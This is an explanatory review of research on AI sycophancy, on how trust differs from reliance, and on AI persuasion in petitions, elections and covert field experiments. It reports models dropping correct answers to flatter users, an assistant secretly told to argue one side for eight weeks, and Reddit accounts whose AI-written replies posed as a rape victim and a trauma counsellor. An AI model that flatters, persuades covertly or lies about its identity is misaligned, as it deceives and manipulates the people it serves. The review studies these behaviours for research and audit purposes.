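In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people considered a conflict with another person and received a sycophantic or a more critical response from an AI. The sycophantic response raised their confidence that they were in the right by about 2.1 points and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about 1.4. It also raised their trust in the AI's performance by 0.4 points and in its morals by 0.5.

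The researchers also varied how humanlike the AI sounded. When the AI was critical, a humanlike manner raised moral trust in it by about 0.4 points. When the AI sounded humanlike, sycophancy added almost nothing to that trust, but it still made people about 2 points surer that they were right.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, and two were sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. The fourth, an "objective" version, had to judge claims on their merits and keep to its answer unless the user gave a good reason to change it. They first tested the models on questions about common myths, with a simulated user who kept insisting on a wrong answer. They then had 200 people each discuss three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions.

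| Version | Correct answers after the user pushed back | Told both sides of a conflict they were not at fault | Discussions that left people less confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% | 13.9% |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 24.6% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% | 9.7% |

Without pushback, all four versions scored 53% to 54% on a general knowledge test. The strongly sycophantic version had the same knowledge as the others but abandoned correct answers when a user objected.

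People trusted the objective version less than the ordinary one, rating it 3.73 out of 5 compared with 4.26. They also found it less respectful and less satisfying than any other version. The two sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one.

That last result can be reconciled with the experiment on personal disputes, where sycophancy did raise trust, because the ordinary version was already quite sycophantic. It agreed with a user's stated view on 71.7% of the questions in one test, where a model that ignored the user's view would agree about half the time. In both studies, people had less trust in an AI that didn't agree as easily, but making an already sycophantic model agree even more didn't raise trust.

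People discussed opinions with the assistant and never saw how the four versions did on the factual questions, so these results don't show that they knowingly chose an inaccurate one. Naveed and Fain also didn't vary agreement and tone separately, so the objective version may have sounded colder. A developer could perhaps recover the lost trust by having the model disagree more kindly. But warmth led to errors in the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained, so the developer would have to check that the kinder model still disagreed.

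In a second study, 198 people did a simple writing task, revising emails with feedback from one of the four versions. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions, even though people trusted some versions less than others.

### Why trust ratings and reliance disagree

People who express the same opinion of a system on a questionnaire can still rely on it differently. They decide each time whether to follow its advice, and that decision can depend on whether they are in a hurry, know something about the subject or have anyone else to ask. In an invented example, Mara and Tom each ask a chatbot six questions, and it gets three of them right. Mara follows all its advice. Tom checks the answers that look odd to him and finds the right one whenever he rejects the chatbot's.

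| User and chatbot | Trust rating (1 to 7) | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara, plain chatbot | 4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 |
| Mara, friendlier chatbot | 6 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 |
| Tom, plain chatbot | 4 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 6 |

The friendlier chatbot raises Mara's trust rating by two points but doesn't change her decisions, because she was already following all the advice. Tom and Mara give the plain chatbot the same rating, but Tom gets two more answers right. The useful measure is the gap between how often someone follows right advice and how often they follow wrong advice, which a trust rating doesn't measure. The gap is zero for Mara and 67 percentage points for Tom.

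In *The Decision to Verify*, participants with more general trust in chatbots were more likely to accept the chatbot's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Each additional standard deviation of trust went with about 1.7 times the odds of accepting a right answer and 2.0 times the odds of accepting a wrong one. Trust helped people on the half of the questions that the chatbot answered correctly and hurt them on the other half, and it had no clear relationship with their total score. If the chatbot had nearly always been right, more trust would have raised scores.

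Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the questions, so some people may have reported more trust because they had just followed the chatbot. The comparison also doesn't show how trust changes over weeks of use.

Distrust can be just as indiscriminate. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much less likely to accept its answer, even when it was right. Participants who said they were more familiar with AI were better at finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, and did no worse when it was right. In *Personalized to Persuade*, by contrast, people who knew more about chatbots rated the assistant as less competent but followed it more often.

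Questionnaires and behavioural tests sometimes measure different kinds of trust. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) asked people whether they trusted an AI's information and also had them play a game with it. Each player received 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number of them to the AI. The points sent were tripled, and the AI decided how many to return. A player who sends 60 points keeps 40, and the AI receives 180. The player ends with 130 points if the AI returns half, or 40 if it returns nothing.

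Players knew that the AI would try to get as many points as possible for itself. A person could reasonably believe everything it said about history and still send it nothing, because an AI that knows history won't necessarily share fairly. A more humanlike design made the AI seem more human everywhere, but its effect on trust varied by country.

People can rely on a chatbot without trusting it if they check its answers, but whether they check seems to be mostly a matter of habit. In *The Decision to Verify*, 82 of the 199 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether they looked. Participants who trusted chatbots more checked less.

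People who checked the chatbot's answers with another AI tool got more answers right, but those who visited a larger number of ordinary websites did not. The researchers had chosen the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading answers in search results, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm the mistake.

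## From experiments to actions and everyday use

Most of the results so far come from studies in which researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot and then rate their opinions. Outside a study, a persuader first has to get people to talk and usually wants them to do something afterwards.

### Signing a real petition

In the petition study of April 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 14,779 UK adults the chance to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition, asylum seekers' right to work and the treatment of mother pigs. Most participants first talked for about seven minutes with a leading AI model that argued for the petition. The rest discussed something neutral, such as recycling. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate page, filled in their details and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

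The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 in the second, in March 2026. The researchers changed some of the petitions and most of the instructions to the models between the two experiments, so the larger effect doesn't show that AI became more persuasive.

The second experiment illustrates the lack of correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing. Of its eight strategies, giving facts about the issue was the best at raising support for a petition but the worst at getting signatures. The table shows the three strategies that produced the most signatures, followed by the fact-based one.

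| Strategy | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model mixes all the strategies as it sees fit | 23.7 |
| Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Move from small promises to bigger ones | 20.6 |
| Give facts about the issue | 16.2 |

People's impressions fit this result. In the first experiment, how much they felt they had learned correlated at 0.87 with the effect on support and at −0.15 with the effect on signing.

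Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. Another statistic does little to change the opinion of someone who already thinks pigs need more space, but that person may never have got round to signing anything.

The choice of method mattered less for signing than for opinions, since even the worst strategy added 16 points.

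Signing a petition takes a minute and costs nothing. In the first experiment, people could also click a button up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation. The conversation added only 2.3 clicks on average, and this gain was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty.

### Petitions written with AI

AI has also been used to help with real petitions, with less success. In 2023, the petition site Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Writers in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access ten weeks before those in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) compared how petitions changed in the first three countries and in Australia over the same weeks.

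When the tool was available, the typical petition grew by about 55 words from a baseline of 110 and became 1.5 school grades harder to read. Recruited readers rated petitions written with access to the tool as considerably more persuasive (by 0.86 SD). But the share of petitions that reached ten signatures fell by 4.7 percentage points relative to Australia (95% interval 1.6 to 7.7).

The tool also made petitions more alike, which may have put people off. Or signatures may depend mostly on how many friends and neighbours the writer can reach, which better prose doesn't change. The model behind the tool is old now, but the result is a good reason to distrust ratings of how persuasive a text seems. The readers who rated the petitions had agreed to read them, while visitors to the site could scroll past.

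### An assistant that argued in secret for eight weeks

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball or sinus treatments. People noticed, but a company that wanted to influence its users could be much subtler. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested how well subtle influence would work in a field experiment, reported in November 2026 in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

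The researchers built an assistant much like ChatGPT, with web search, voice and a choice of two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and fewer than one in a thousand (4,423) enrolled. For the first four weeks, participants did paid tasks, such as planning a trip, to get used to the assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

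| Group | People | The assistant for eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Secretly argued against their view | About autumn |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | About autumn |
| Open persuasion | 632 | Ordinary | Argued openly against their view |

The subject was universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The researchers chose it because few Americans have fixed opinions about it and it fits into conversations about jobs, money and automation. In the stealth group, the assistant could mention it at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fit naturally. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, so this everyday use was partly paid.

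The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to hear about basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then gave all three groups an economic news story and suggested topics to start conversations, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations.

The eight weeks moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (SD) towards the side the assistant argued for (95% interval from just below zero to 0.069). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as far. On whether the government should pay every adult $1,500 a month, the effect of the eight weeks corresponds to about 1 person in a hundred, and that of the single conversation to about 21.

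### Why lack of exposure doesn't explain the gap

The 0.034 SD is an average over the whole stealth group, including the 40% who never heard about basic income. Assume that the secret instruction had no effect on those people. The average effect on the others must then have been:

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.06 SD

This is still about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. If the brief mentions had worked as well as that conversation, the average effect for the whole group would have been about 0.22 SD (0.60 × 0.36).

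Velez and colleagues do a stricter version of this calculation. The assistant sometimes mentioned basic income without arguing its assigned side, so they divide by 0.51, the increase in the share of people who heard the intended argument. This gives 0.068 SD. This version makes the same assumption, that the instruction affected people only through those arguments, and also assumes that the instruction didn't make anyone less likely to hear them.

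A better explanation is that the assistant said less about basic income, about 54 words in a typical stealth conversation compared with 212 in the open one. A user who asks for help with a budget and gets two sentences on basic income has little reason to dwell on them.

An earlier test on the same platform supports this. The researchers secretly told the assistant to defend social media's effects on mental health, and paid people to discuss that subject with it. It moved opinions by 0.17 SD more than a balanced assistant did. So an assistant with a hidden aim can still persuade people if they discuss the topic with it. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and had almost disappeared after nine.

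The effect of the arguments about basic income may also have faded before the final survey. Among people who had a conversation suited to the topic in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect was 0.099 SD, about three times the overall figure. This group wasn't random, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The researchers also report that people with more openings for the topic heard more than twice as many persuasive arguments as those with few (1.87 compared with 0.78 per person), but were no more persuaded. The difference was only about one argument per person, which weakens this evidence. If each argument moved opinions by 0.03 SD, the experiment was too small to detect the effect of one more.

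The participants may have been harder to persuade than the usual paid survey-takers. In a trial on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, one conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude, compared with 0.36 SD in the field experiment. The researchers didn't design the two tests to be compared, but the gap suggests that other Prolific studies may overstate how far a chatbot would move ordinary voters.

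People in the stealth group partly noticed the secret persuasion. They found the assistant slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although their trust and actual use didn't change. A company could persuade more aggressively, but more people would notice. It could also train a model to be more persuasive, which this experiment didn't try.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

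People post on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum behind OpenAI's persuasion test, because they want others to argue with them, so a persuader there already has an audience. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI there on people who didn't know they were in an experiment, posting AI-written replies from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users. They abandoned the study after a backlash.

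According to Linch, the Zurich accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of real users for changing minds. Linch compares this with OpenAI's test, where GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile, and takes the difference as a sign that laboratory tests understate what models can do. But the two percentiles can't be directly compared, because OpenAI's comes from graders' scores for single replies, while the Zurich figure ranks accounts against users.

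The accounts also lied about who they were. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor and another as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Most human users presumably argue as themselves, so the ranking reflects both the quality of the arguments and the advantage of an invented identity. The human users also were not randomly assigned to posts, and may have picked harder ones.

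The main ethical objection is that the posters never agreed to take part. Someone might tell a supposed fellow victim of abuse things they would never tell a machine or a researcher. Linch considers the study unethical but also more realistic for that reason, since people who use AI to do harm will lie too. This is probably true, but researchers can study covert persuasion with consent. Participants in the basic income experiment had agreed to a study in which they might see persuasive information, though this may have put some of them on their guard.

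### Campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

Voters rarely ask campaigns to argue with them, but before the US midterm elections in November 2026, some campaigns tried to start conversations with AI text messages. According to a Republican strategist in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a person almost always writes the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that even Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who described himself as "personally pretty against AI", used it.

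Few voters reply to campaign chatbots. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) describes one of the larger attempts. Before the state's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters. By the group's own count, just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%. Tadepalli cites a midterm campaign with a reply rate of 1.7%, where 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

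Vendors give higher figures. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which sells AI texting, told NPR that his company had sent 2.5 million messages that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred messages. NPR also reported that 5% to 10% of people reply, which could be consistent with his figures if each person got between five and ten messages.

If all 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin had a full conversation and one in 25 changed sides, as in the experiment on the 2024 presidential election, the campaign would have gained about 400 voters, or 0.04% of those it texted. Voters know less about local judges than about Donald Trump, so the true rate could be higher, but even one in ten would mean only 1,000 voters in a race that Taylor won easily.

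An ordinary reminder to vote may do more. In the 2018 midterms, text messages raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds*. Among 1.1 million people, that would mean 2,750 extra voters, though not all of them would vote for the sender's candidate. People have also grown tired of political texts since 2018. Jessica Alter, who helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that AI shouldn't be used to "rescue channels that people already hate".

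Some people in the texting business object to using generative AI to talk to voters. Josh Justice, who runs the texting platform Peerly, thinks it is unethical and says campaigns should at least disclose it immediately. California and North Dakota require disclosure in the first message. Nathan Rifkin, whose company works for progressive groups, worries about false information and about voters goading a bot into saying something horrific in the candidate's name.

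### Asking a chatbot how to vote

A voter who asks a chatbot for advice has already given it their attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude how to vote strategically in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. She wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt, who briefly looked likely to reach the second round. Claude linked to voter guides and then recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. Bass and Raman advanced, and Pratt lost.

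Such requests are a tiny share of what people ask. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. About 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, or about 25 of the 250,000 conversations sampled. An earlier analysis, Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, found that politics made up about half a percent of conversations, close to the share for home furnishing, and that 3% of the political ones ended in advice or a recommendation. In states with primaries in May, the political share rose by about 20%.

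However, a small share of conversations can involve many voters. If someone has 500 conversations with a chatbot in a year and asks about an election in one of them, that is only 0.2% of their conversations, but the answer may influence their vote. Luettgau and colleagues estimate that 13% of eligible voters in Britain ask chatbots about elections.

Chatbots may also favour a party without anyone telling them to. A study described in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* found that they presented the Republicans' economic message more coherently than the Democrats'. It suggested that models reproduce a message better when a party repeats it consistently across its campaign material, official records and the press. A clearer summary could make a party more appealing, but the finding doesn't show whether any votes changed.

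### The cost of a persuaded voter

A campaign has to pay to get people into a conversation as well as for the conversation itself. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that together these cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter with a chatbot, compared with $100 with traditional campaign methods.

A basic estimate of the cost of persuading one voter is the cost of one conversation divided by the share of people it persuades. In the first experiment, a chatbot raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points. If getting one person to talk to the chatbot cost $8 (an invented figure), each persuaded voter would cost 8 / 0.13, or about $62. Newer models had a 20-point effect on the same issue, which would lower the cost to about $40.

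These estimates don't mean that a campaign with $10 million should spend it all on chatbots, because the people who are easiest to reach will talk first and each further conversation will probably cost more. Chen and colleagues conclude that traditional methods are much easier to scale. Their estimate also comes from a simulation, and the experiments behind it used Claude models from 2024 and early 2025, which persuaded people about as well as campaign videos did. Better models would make each conversation more valuable to a campaign, but people wouldn't necessarily be more willing to talk to them.

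### Weak persuasion, weak reach or poor detection

AI persuades people well in experiments, but Tadepalli looked for its influence in the 2026 midterm elections and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet the Republicans lost badly. Polls also underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas a late swing caused by AI should have helped the Republicans, who used it most.

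This is poor evidence about chatbots, because an advertisement with AI-generated pictures can't answer a voter's objections as a chatbot can. The Republicans might also have lost by more without it. Polls can miss by four points for many reasons, and an error that large could easily hide a one-point effect.

Tadepalli's other example is foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five, and none got past the second level of a six-level scale measuring how far such operations spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But OpenAI can report only on the operations it catches, and successful ones might be better at hiding.

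Linch takes the lack of visible influence as a sign that AI is less persuasive than the experiments suggest. The basic income experiment counts against this, at least for conversation, because one open conversation greatly changed the views of the same kind of voters whose views barely changed in eight weeks of ordinary use.

Part of the disagreement is about what persuasion includes. Tadepalli points out that a canvasser has to stop people from slamming the door before making any argument. If persuasion includes getting people to listen, the experiments leave out a large part of it, since their participants had already agreed to listen. The low reply rates to campaign texts don't show that AI is bad at this part, though, because humans wrote most of the opening messages.

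Simon sees several bottlenecks: getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. The disinformation researcher Ethan Porter told The Spokesman-Review that it will be very hard to get people to engage with these chatbots outside experiments. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Tappin argues that a message's impact depends on how many people it reaches as well as how far it moves each of them. Hackenburg and colleagues add that reach varies far more between messages than persuasiveness does. For example, a chatbot that wins over 10% of 10,000 people gains 1,000 supporters, while a video that wins over 0.5% of a million gains 5,000.

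Weak reach is a good explanation for campaigns, which have to find their own audience, but it works less well for a company that already has millions of users. In the basic income experiment, the assistant reached 60% of the stealth group but hardly persuaded them, because it had to keep its argument short to stay unnoticed.

AI may also have some influence that nobody can measure. A simple experiment needs about 120 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.36 SD, but about 13,600 per group for one of 0.034 SD. Velez and colleagues needed only 2,566 people in total because they had asked about basic income repeatedly beforehand. Even so, their estimate for the monthly payment of $1,500 ranged from 1.6 percentage points in the wrong direction to 3.7 in the right one, a shift large enough to decide many close elections.

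Effects that build up over time are even harder to detect. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) studied partisan news in *Dynamic Persuasion* and found that one short article or video could influence people for up to a week. They also calculated that an experiment to measure the combined effect of several would need an unrealistic number of participants. Campaigns make effects harder to study by keeping quiet about what they do. Vendors told NPR that their clients don't want to go public, partly because nobody knows how voters would react.

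A hidden campaign by an AI company should be easier to detect in a chatbot's replies than in voters' opinions. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors regularly send the same questions to the major chatbots and check whether the answers have become more political. Such an audit could miss a chatbot that argues differently with each user, as the chatbot in their experiment did.
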